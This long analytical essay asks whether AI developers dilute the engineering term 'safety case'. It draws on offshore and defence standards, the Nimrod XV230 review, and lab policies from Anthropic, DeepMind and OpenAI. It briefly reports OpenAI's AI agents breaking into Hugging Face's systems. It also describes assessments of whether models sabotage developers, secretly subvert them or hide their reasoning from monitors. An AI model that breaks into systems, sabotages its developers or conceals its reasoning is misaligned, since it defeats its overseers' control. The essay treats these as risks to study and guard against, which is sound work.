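The table below compares the offshore regulations with Issue 8 of Def Stan 00-56, Part 2 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 and UL 4600. The last two columns cover less than the others. For ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, "absent" means the feature is not among the components or in the stated scope. For UL 4600, it means the feature is not in the core definitions, but the detailed clauses go further.

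| Feature | Offshore regulations (2015) | Def Stan 00-56, Issue 8 | ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (2022) | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined system and operating context | Required (schedule of contents) | Required (5.7.2, 10.2.2) | Implied (5.3.1, context) | Required (definition of "safety case") |
| Systematic hazard identification | Required (regulation 16, with HSE's principles) | Required (9.1.1, 9.1.2) | Absent | Implied (definition of "risk"; 6.1.1.3.a, adding up risks) |
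| Risk criterion set outside the case | Required in general terms (legal duty to reduce risk) | Required (9.9.2, criteria agreed in the safety management plan) | Absent | Absent (definitions of "safe" and "acceptable") |
| Explicit argument from evidence to claim | Implied (regulation 16, "demonstrate") | Required (10.2.2) | Required (5.3.4, 5.3.5) | Required (definition of "safety case") |
| Upkeep through the system's life | Required (rules on revision and review) | Required (10.2.8, 10.2.13) | Implied (scope includes maintaining the case) | Absent |
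| Named duty holder | Required (definition of duty holder) | Required (0.3, 1.5.1) | Absent | Absent |
| Independent review with power to refuse | Required (acceptance before operation) | Implied (0.6, 8.3.1) | Absent | Absent |

Under Def Stan 00-56, the supplier has some say over the risk criterion, which is set out in the safety management plan. The Ministry must agree to that plan before any safety work begins, so the supplier cannot choose the criterion to fit the results.

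Independent review is weaker in defence than it is offshore. An Independent Safety Auditor may examine the supplier's evidence on the Ministry's behalf, but Issue 8 mentions this auditor only "if one is appointed" and gives them no power to stop the system from entering service. The accountable person can decide that a risk is not tolerable, which amounts to refusal. But that person belongs to the Ministry, which also wants the equipment. An offshore regulator has no interest in whether a particular platform starts production.

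### The thin meaning and the thick one

Def Stan 00-56 defines "safety case" in one sentence, in the thin sense of a document with a certain kind of content. In the thick sense, the document is also part of an arrangement in which a named person is accountable for the risk, someone else has set or agreed the criterion for judging it, and a reviewer can refuse permission. The contract terms around the definition establish much of this arrangement, as regulations do in the offshore industry.

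Suppose an AI developer writes a document arguing that its new model is safe to release to adults through the developer's own app. The argument is clear, and the evidence includes capability evaluations and a study of how people use the previous model. The developer chose the acceptable level of risk itself, no outsider could have stopped the release, and nobody has to update the document afterwards.

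This document could have the structure that ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 requires. If its argument is compelling, it could also satisfy the definition in Def Stan 00-56. But it would not meet the standard's contractual requirements, because no customer agreed the risk criterion and the developer has no duty to maintain the case. It would fail under the offshore regulations for similar reasons, and because no regulator accepted it before release.

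Whether the company has diluted the term therefore depends on what its usage is compared with. Buhl and colleagues cite the Ministry's 2007 standard for their definition, but quoting one sentence of it does not commit them to the rest. The objection that the term has been diluted is stronger if a developer cites the standard to suggest that its document has passed the kind of scrutiny that a military or offshore safety case receives.

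Only the argument and the context are required or implied in all four columns of the table, so a document that lacks either falls short of every definition. A developer who published evaluation scores without explaining why they show that a particular use is safe would not have written a safety case, even in the thin sense.

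## Was the term already used loosely before AI?

Many engineers used the term loosely before AI writers did, although the charge that AI writers diluted it assumes otherwise. In the 2000s, two official inquiries and some of the leading researchers on safety cases criticized documents that were called safety cases but did little to show that anything was safe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

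### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in October 2009. His terms of reference, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, also included assessing how people compile safety cases in general.

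Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and collected in a bay low in the fuselage, where a very hot duct ignited it. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturers had created the danger by fitting the duct around 1969, adding equipment to it around 1979 and installing permanent refuelling gear around 1989.

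Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of that aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005.

BAE Systems listed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, a fire involving the duct (H73), but did not assess it properly. According to the executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. H73 was in both groups, so the two percentages overlap. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained.

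The customer could have found out by reading the reports. But the project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the work, did not read the reports carefully, and never properly appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to audit them. It then classified the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, the same kind of duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

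QinetiQ was supposed to provide a second opinion. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and later signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

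Haddon-Cave thought this happened because the people involved already believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of successful flying. They therefore expected to learn nothing from the safety case and treated it as a paperwork exercise. He judged that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Nobody can test that judgement, but it is plausible, because the relevant hazard was already on the list and somebody only had to follow it up.

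The failure was also expensive. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case at more than £3 million. Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry seek repayment from BAE Systems for both safety cases, and the Ministry agreed in principle.

### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave concluded that military safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's, had led to a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He listed twelve shortcomings, including that consultants padded their reports to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and some might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. They described old aircraft as originally designed and ignored decades of wear. Auditors paid more attention to whether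 people had followed the process than to whether the result was any good.

People writing safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have asked what might make it unsafe. Haddon-Cave called the results self-fulfilling prophecies, and this was the most damaging shortcoming for a document meant to justify a claim.

Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about the railways at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Another inspector said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

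In the Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. But he also called them invaluable, wanted the Ministry to keep them, and described the Nimrod safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Critics have sometimes made his findings sound like a verdict on the whole method. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, for example, reports that the review cited "the use of safety cases" as a major contributor to the accident. This is a little too strong, since a missed opportunity to prevent the accident is a reason to write better safety cases rather than to stop writing them.

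### The proposal to call them "risk cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry to change the name as well as the practice, and recommended that safety cases become "risk cases" to focus attention on the fact that "they are about managing risk, not assuming safety". He thought the old name encouraged authors to start from the conclusion that a system was safe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, had a similar concern. They thought that, since no system is absolutely safe, a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and say where more work was needed.

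Haddon-Cave also proposed a new definition to replace the one in Defence Standard 00-56: "A Risk Case is reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP." This is shorter and easier to understand, but it leaves out the structured argument, the body of evidence and the operating context. "Confirmation" is also an odd choice, given his worry about self-fulfilling prophecies. In his 2017 speech, he misquoted the old definition as requiring a "comprehensive" case. The actual word is "comprehensible", which is much closer to what he wanted.

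The Ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave (2009), in the statement *Nimrod Review*, noted with approval. The new name was among the four it rejected. (Another was a suggestion that the post of "Director General Change" become "Director General Stability".) The responses are set out in MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, an audit of the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator that the Ministry created after the review:

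| Haddon-Cave's recommendation | The Ministry's response |
|---|---|
| Rename safety cases "risk cases" | Rejected |
| Replace the definition in Defence Standard 00-56 | Accepted for aircraft, but under the name "safety case" |
| Make the regulator the owner of each case | Duty holders own the case in service, and the regulator audits it |
| Stop outsourcing the work to industry | Agreed in principle, but industry still supplies the initial design safety case |
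| Give front-line operators and maintainers a major role | Accepted |

The Ministry kept the name "safety case", saying that the term was "widely used and well understood" in defence and civilian industry and that a change would cause confusion. It also believed that it could achieve Haddon-Cave's aim without the new name.

"Widely used" was true, but Haddon-Cave had just described a dozen ways people misunderstood what a safety case was for. The Ministry also added to the confusion it wanted to avoid by accepting a new definition for aircraft while its general standard contained another. The MAA said in its 2011/12 update that the next edition of the standard would include the new definition. But the 2023 edition essentially keeps the old one, so the new definition was either never added or later removed.

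It is harder to judge whether the Ministry achieved the aim without adopting the name. The audit panel found that operators were increasingly involved in safety cases, but it did not examine in detail whether the documents had become shorter or more consistent.

The dispute is a precedent for the one about AI. Haddon-Cave wanted to abandon a respected name because bad practice had grown up under it, whereas Khlaaf and Myers West want to stop the name being used for documents that don't deserve it. All three assume that the name affects how carefully people think, which the Ministry doubted. Some AI authors have since revived "risk case" for a different purpose.

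### Diagrams, shelves and missing critics

Some of the sharpest complaints came from people who had developed the method. Kelly's research at York in the 1990s helped establish the idea that a safety case needs an explicit argument. In 2007, he and Ibrahim Habli published a paper subtitled "Would the Real Safety Case Please Stand Up?", about the difference between a safety case and a depiction of one. Haddon-Cave quotes their warning that an argument drawn in GSN can create an "illusion of truth".

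On the gas platform described earlier, for example, the operator could draw a box for the claim that the two safeguards do not fail together, and connect it to a box labelled "wiring drawings". The diagram would look complete even if the drawings showed that both safeguards used the same detectors, and a reader would have to open the drawings to find out. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, which few readers would check in this way.

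In 2008, Kelly asked in the title of an article whether safety cases were working, and described seven traps, which Haddon-Cave summarises in his speech. Kelly's "biggest bear-trap" was to treat the document as the goal, when the goal should be a compelling argument. He also criticised "shelf-ware", meaning safety cases so inaccessible that everyone is happy never to look at them again, and "apologetic" safety cases, whose writers explain away a design fault because fixing it would cost too much. Another trap was an imbalance of skills. A safety case needs someone to write it and someone to challenge it, and Kelly thought the skill of challenging was too often missing.

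These complaints show that people used the term for very different things, but the critics were also judging those things against a standard. Kelly could describe shelf-ware as a failed safety case only because he had a clear idea of a successful one.

### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, began *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) by observing that different definitions of "safety case" "seem to be rife". To avoid confusion, she used "assurance case" as the general term and kept "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe.

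She objects that such an argument invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and overlook the rest. An engineer who has to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so. The regulator may then make the same mistake. In Rae and Ladkin's *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 exchange among safety engineers, Andrew Rae restates her concern that the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when it should be their adversary. The Nimrod fits this description well, since everyone involved started out believing the aircraft was safe.

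Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, replied that he doubted the problem was so serious. If it were, he asked, why did the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the American regulator not suffer from it "in spades"? A rail engineer in the same exchange agreed with Leveson about the bias but considered it a natural human failing, found in every kind of regulation. These replies show that abolishing safety cases would not abolish confirmation bias, but not that the bias is equally strong everywhere. An inspector with a list of required parts can at least notice that one is missing, whereas a reader following an argument may never think of a hazard its author forgot.

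In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, all at York, rejected some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development. But they thought the risk of confirmation bias was credible and deserved consideration.

One practical answer is to put the objections into the safety case. Engineers call these objections "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. The author has to state each defeater and then either answer it or weaken the claim. Researchers have extended the standard notations so that diagrams can include these objections and answers. In its current standard, the Ministry asks suppliers to look for counter-evidence.

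For the Nimrod, the claim might have been that the risk of a fire at the duct was tolerable. One defeater would be that fuel can overflow during refuelling and run into the bay, and another would be that a duct had already ruptured on XV227. The project team could not have answered either by pointing to the aircraft's thirty years of flying, because the permanent refuelling equipment was about half that age and the rupture was recent.

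Defeaters probably help, but the author usually writes them, and an author who believes a system is safe may choose objections that are easy to answer. They work better if someone else supplies them, ideally someone who benefits from finding a real defeater. They don't help if the reviewer doesn't read the document.

### Is there evidence that safety cases work?

Nobody has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and two colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. This is a significant admission because all three work at the university where GSN was developed and have spent much of their careers on the method.

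The most relevant earlier work was a 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. They collected seven claims that people make for assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they offer an efficient route to certification. But their findings came from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Practitioners' often positive views of safety cases are poor evidence, because a bad safety case can also make people feel confident. For example, the Nimrod project team would presumably have told an interviewer in 2005 that its safety case had gone well.

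Other publications describe large projects that used safety cases successfully. Habli and colleagues call these accounts little more than detailed anecdotes. The projects differ too much to compare, and nobody knows how they would have turned out with another method.

Better evidence would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare, companies seldom publish their safety cases, and no company wants to pay for the safety work on a system twice so researchers can compare the results. Most other safety methods have the same problem. Habli and colleagues therefore think the useful question is whether and when safety cases are better than the alternatives. Some engineers argue that detailed, prescriptive standards for each industry would be a better use of the money.

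They outline a study that could begin to answer this for aircraft software. Engineers would justify the software with a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log, or the documents that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well the engineers understood how software failures could cause harm, then count safety incidents involving the software over five years.

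The authors suggest that the answer may depend on how familiar the system is. A clearer and more rigorous argument might make very little difference for software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, but it might reduce incidents for software that steers an aircraft along the taxiway without a pilot. If so, safety cases would be most useful for new technologies, which would favour using them for AI. But these are hypotheses, and the authors expected the study to be expensive and were unsure whether industry would pay for it.

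The weak evidence is a problem for both sides of the AI dispute. AI writers justify safety cases by their use in dangerous industries, which is well documented, but nobody has measured how well they worked there. The engineers have no data showing that an AI developer who departs from traditional practice will have more accidents, so they have to rely on the reasons behind each requirement, such as the requirement to check that two safeguards do not share a fault.

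### What is left of the charge of dilution?

The term was already used loosely before AI writers adopted it. Researchers disagreed about what a safety case was for, and UK Ministry of Defence guidance used it both to demonstrate and manage safety and to show compliance with the law. Habli and colleagues asked whether safety cases could do everything claimed for them. Engineers had also complained about most of the faults an AI developer might be accused of, including starting from the conclusion and forgetting the document after approval.

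The term's core meaning was stable, however. The Ministry's general standard kept the established definition, and critics such as Kelly wanted authors to meet it. Only Haddon-Cave's definition left out the argument, and it did not replace the old one. The charge therefore holds in a weaker form, since an AI developer who calls test results alone a safety case is repeating a mistake that engineers had already identified in their own industries. The engineers' criticism is also hard to dismiss as professional jealousy, because they had found fault with safety cases for aircraft and railways too.

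Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become another form of paper safety. Adding the missing features may not be enough to prevent this. The Nimrod's safety case had a numbered list of hazards, a customer who could have refused the work and an independent adviser, but the adviser signed while hazard H73 was still open.

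## How do AI governance texts define and use the term?

People writing about AI took up the term in 2024, and those who defined it most carefully borrowed the engineers' wording. They mainly changed the claim that a safety case has to support. Most of them ask whether an AI system might cause a catastrophe rather than whether it is safe in general. AI companies have used the term less consistently. Anthropic promised something close to a safety case under a different name. OpenAI described safety cases as a distant goal in September 2026, but in November it described them as a process it had already introduced.

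### Safe, or unlikely to cause a catastrophe?

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, one of the first long treatments of safety cases for AI. They defined a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds. A developer could argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

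Clymer and his colleagues also suggested that a regulator should read an opposing "risk case" alongside the safety case, as a court hears a prosecution and a defence. Haddon-Cave had wanted risk cases to replace safety cases after the Nimrod crash. Clymer and his colleagues would use the risk case to challenge the safety case, a kind of criticism that Kelly thought was too often missing.

The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began its own programme that August. Geoffrey Irving, who announced it, described a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe within a particular training or deployment context. His definition is close to the Ministry of Defence's but adds training. A developer might reasonably worry about a model that can act on computers even before its release, whereas a gas platform is harmless until it is built.

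Buhl and colleagues (October 2024) also limit their paper to catastrophes, by which they mean tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption to the social and political order. They chose this limit because AI companies' policies focus on such risks, but they accept that developers could use safety cases for other risks.

Offshore safety cases are also narrow. They cover major accidents and leave out most of the ways a worker can get hurt. But a major accident offshore includes a fire that could kill one person, so a model could have a good safety case in the AI sense and still cause harms that would be central to an offshore one. A reader could not tell this from the term "safety case" alone.

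### The fullest of the early definitions

Buhl and colleagues take their definition from the Ministry of Defence's 2007 standard and divide it into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They change "safe" to "safe enough", meaning that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. They say that the reader of a safety case should assume the system is unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons to think otherwise.

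They also require the claim to be about an outcome, such as that the risk is acceptable. Showing that a design follows a standard supports a claim about the product, and showing that the developer used the best available tests supports a claim about the process. Many AI company documents consist largely of claims about process, so this requirement excludes many of them.

#### What their example contains

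One sketch of a safety case concerns an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use. Another AI system monitors activity and reports suspected misuse to a staff member. The objective is for the model to have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

The argument is of Clymer's first kind, an "inability argument", which claims that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. The developer divides this into claims that the model lacks particular dangerous capabilities, called red lines, and tests the model for each one. The evidence would include a report on how the developer identified the risks, expert advice on where to draw the red lines, the test results and the code that produced them, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

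The threshold of 1 in 10 million a year is very demanding by British standards. It is 2,000 times lower than HSE's proposed limit for an industrial accident that kills fifty or more people, and it applies to an event at least twenty times as deadly. A developer could not show from experience that the rate was below this threshold, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

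The safety case therefore depends almost entirely on its argument. Tests can show that a model failed to carry out a set of cyberattacks, but someone must still explain why that failure means the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 1,000 people. Buhl and colleagues do not give that explanation. They say that their sketch is an illustration and that they do not claim such a case would be sound. The sketch is useful because it shows where the explanation should go.

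The sketch also covers how to keep the safety case up to date. Users and developers find ways to get more out of a model after its release, for instance by giving it better tools, so the developer tests with a margin. In the example, the margin covers a year of such expected improvements and further training that uses more than a tenth of the original training's computing power. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. The offshore rule similarly requires a revision after a material change, but here nobody outside the company enforces the requirement.

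#### Following a policy is not enough

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a company-wide policy on how to test models and what to do if they are dangerous. When Buhl and colleagues wrote, sixteen companies had promised to publish one and four had done so. A framework typically sets capability thresholds above which the company must add safeguards.

Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended network without help. Its new model fails to do this in testing, so the company releases it without the safeguards. The company has followed its policy, but the threshold may be too high, since a model that can do nine-tenths of the work might be enough for a criminal who can do the rest.

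Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case has to justify the developer's framework as well as show that the developer followed it. The developer would have to argue that models below the threshold are safe enough to release in the way it plans. This is probably the most useful distinction in their paper, because it separates a safety case from a compliance report, which a company could easily publish and call a safety case.

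#### Who reads it

Their paper is less clear about who reviews a safety case. According to the executive summary, an independent third party, such as an auditor, typically reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker. In the main text, the reviewer is "an internal or external actor", and the paper includes a sketch of a review done entirely within the company. The decision-maker could be a regulator or the developer's own board.

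The looser of the two descriptions would let a developer write the case, have one of its own employees review it and ask its own board to approve it. Buhl and colleagues had reason to allow for this, since no regulator was then asking for safety cases and a company that wanted to make one would have had to start internally. But readers who know the term from offshore regulation would expect the stricter version.

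In February 2025, Benjamin Hilton, Buhl, Tomek Korbak and Irving published another paper from the UK institute. They described safety cases as clear, assessable arguments for the safety of a system in a given context, which a developer can use to persuade a decision-maker such as a board, a customer or a third party. The word "assessable" usefully adds the requirement that a reader be able to check the argument. They also argued that safety cases would help companies keep the voluntary frontier AI safety commitments they had made in Seoul in 2024.

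### Company policies

#### Anthropic's "affirmative case"

In the 2025 version of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" for models above a certain level of capability. According to the wording quoted in the LessWrong post *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the case must identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced those risks "to acceptable levels".

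This wording fairly directly requires two of the seven features, hazard identification and an argument. "Affirmative" also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. But the wording covers only misaligned goals, so it would not apply to a model that faithfully helped a terrorist. It also doesn't state what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. High-risk decisions went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission. Neither is a regulator, although both could in principle object to a decision.

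Anthropic researchers used the term "safety case" in November 2024, when they published three sketches of what part of one might look like for a more capable model. To show that the model would not sabotage its developers, one sketch relied on examining the model's internal workings, another on monitoring and restricting its actions, and the third on showing that training had given it no incentive for sabotage. The researchers acknowledged the assumptions each would need.

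The third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, is built around "Risk Reports". Haddon-Cave would probably have preferred "risk" to "safety", because he complained that the term "safety case" suggests the author has already decided the system is safe. Conlin and colleagues, however, suspected that the word "report" encourages writers to describe instead of argue. A Risk Report that did contain a good argument would still be closer to the engineering definition than a document called a safety case that did not.

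#### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses the term in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level", a level at which the model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. It describes this review as a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. It also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

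According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council must approve the plan for responding to a dangerous capability. This is a real check because the council can refuse, but its members work for the same company as the people who want to release the model.

OpenAI's safety reviewers had less power. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversaw the decision.

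OpenAI introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework draws on standards for managing AI risk, including ISO 42001. OpenAI's announcement listed risk assessment, incident response and advice from outside experts among the subjects covered. It did not mention safety cases, though OpenAI used the term in a headline four months later.

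### OpenAI's September guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, followed a summer in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The document's guidelines concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

OpenAI says that "structured safety documentation" should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, it says, this documentation would "rise to the level of" safety cases, which it defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" of the sort that other safety-critical industries use. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework for these practices.

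OpenAI uses the term fairly carefully. The definition includes structure, evidence and argument, and OpenAI admits that its documents may not yet qualify. It says that each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's definition is looser than the Ministry of Defence's because it requires only an argument "about risk", not an argument that a system is safe for a given use. Such an argument could conclude that the risk is high or unknown. OpenAI presumably intends the argument to show that a run may go ahead, but the definition does not mention an acceptable level of risk or a particular operating context. It also cites the practice of other industries rather than a standard.

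OpenAI drops the distinction in the next paragraph, where it introduces the guidelines as things that "should be part of such safety cases". A reader who started there would think the whole list describes a safety case.

#### Who reviews a training run

The fullest account of the review process comes from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, where Bu Shuqing summarised the guidelines in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The review has several steps:

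- After the training team finishes the document, another member of staff writes a "dissent report", which looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond to it.
- The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
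- Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the document, and auditors get enough access to check whether its contents are true.
- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan for pausing every affected run.

The senior leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

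Several of these steps address criticisms that engineers had made of their own industries. In the dissent report, someone other than the author is responsible for supplying defeaters. The auditors can examine more than the document itself, which HSE's inspectors do not do when they accept an offshore safety case. The Nimrod project team would have found hazard H73 harder to ignore if a named manager's pay had depended on it.

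The individual vetoes are the largest change from the *Preparedness Framework*. In 2025, OpenAI's leadership could overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Under the guidelines, the head of safety could stop a training run even if the research department and the chief scientist wanted it to continue. Refusal is more likely than it would be under a vote, because only one veto holder has to object.

All three vetoes belong to executives of the company that wants to train the model. The Ministry of Defence's arrangements share this weakness. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff as well, so that they would not all belong to one level of management. He thought that doing everything on the full list would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current position, but doubted that it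 would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about what he called "the enumeration pattern", presumably meaning that a list of known risks leaves out the ones nobody has thought of.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines are also limited to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI said that they do not cover the use of a model by its own staff or by the public. An offshore safety case with the same gap would cover building the platform but not running it. The guidelines do at least apply at an earlier stage than the documents that Feakins and colleagues criticised for considering safety only at release.

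#### How the qualifications got lost

Some press reports were less careful than OpenAI. Bu wrote that OpenAI "requires" companies or teams to finish a systematic *anquan lunzheng* (roughly, "safety argument") before starting or continuing a run. Bu used this phrase for both "structured safety documentation" and "safety case", and so presented OpenAI's ideal as its minimum. According to the headline, executives have a veto.

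*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, mainly reports that executives *should* have a safety case. It uses the same phrase for the safety case and the documentation, so readers could not have learned from it that OpenAI distinguished the two.

These are small changes, and both outlets reported that OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice. But the Ministry of Defence revised its whole safety standard over the difference between "should" and "must". The reports are also typical of how the term spreads. A company writes that it hopes to produce safety cases eventually, and within a day some readers believe that it requires them.

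### Did OpenAI have safety cases by November?

OpenAI itself dropped the qualifications seven weeks later. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, states, "We've introduced new processes such as safety cases", without adding that these were an aspiration or that OpenAI was comparing itself with a standard it had not reached.

Taken literally, the November statement goes further than the September one. It describes the safety case as something OpenAI had already introduced and as part of the reason the company was releasing models more slowly, whereas in September a safety case was something OpenAI's documentation might one day become.

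OpenAI might reply that it had introduced a process, and that a process can exist before its results are good. According to both Chinese reports, OpenAI was already putting the September guidelines into effect when it published them, so by November some teams had probably written documents, received dissent reports and faced possible vetoes. On this reading the sentence is true, but "safety cases" now means whatever the process produces and no longer requires the "comprehensive" arguments of September.

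OpenAI may also have finished its framework in those seven weeks, and its documents may now meet the September definition. That would be quick for a company that had just said how hard it was to match the rigour of nuclear power, a field in which Britain has been writing safety cases for decades. OpenAI would also have had good reason to announce it.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's work on safety cases was real. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published in October by three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, states that Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's "safety cases program" after joining from the UK institute in 2025. Korbak had co-written the institute's 2025 paper on safety cases. OpenAI therefore had people who knew the careful definitions well.

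OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers around the time of the September guidelines. They warned that the dismissals would make other staff afraid to raise concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns. The dispute matters for dissent reports, which are only useful if the people who write them feel free to be blunt, but it does not settle what OpenAI's safety cases contain.

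#### Review in the November text

The November post covers more of a model's life cycle than the September guidelines. OpenAI divides the life cycle into research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. This improves on a safety case that stops at training, because the operating context changes when a model moves from an isolated computer to an employee's laptop.

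The wording is weaker on who reviews these decisions. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. "May" could mean that the group reviews only the difficult cases, or simply that it has the right to review them. An offshore operator would not get its regulator's permission to start if review of its safety case were optional.

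#### The outside assessors

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations. The company describes their work as "complementing our safety cases", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The phrase suggests that safety cases already exist and that the assessments are separate from them.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers.

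Apollo's task looks more like part of a safety case than anything in OpenAI's two posts, because it consists of claims that could turn out to be false. Apollo will assess whether:

- training gave the model no incentive for subversion;
- strong tests fail to make the model attempt subversion;
- the model has not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it;
- any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

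The four claims depend on one another, which a list does not show. If a model can hide its reasoning, detecting no attempt is weak evidence that it made none, so a failure of the last claim would undermine the two before it. The two safeguards on the gas platform had the same problem because they shared a set of detectors. A safety case would have to make this dependence explicit and explain why the four claims together make the risk acceptable.

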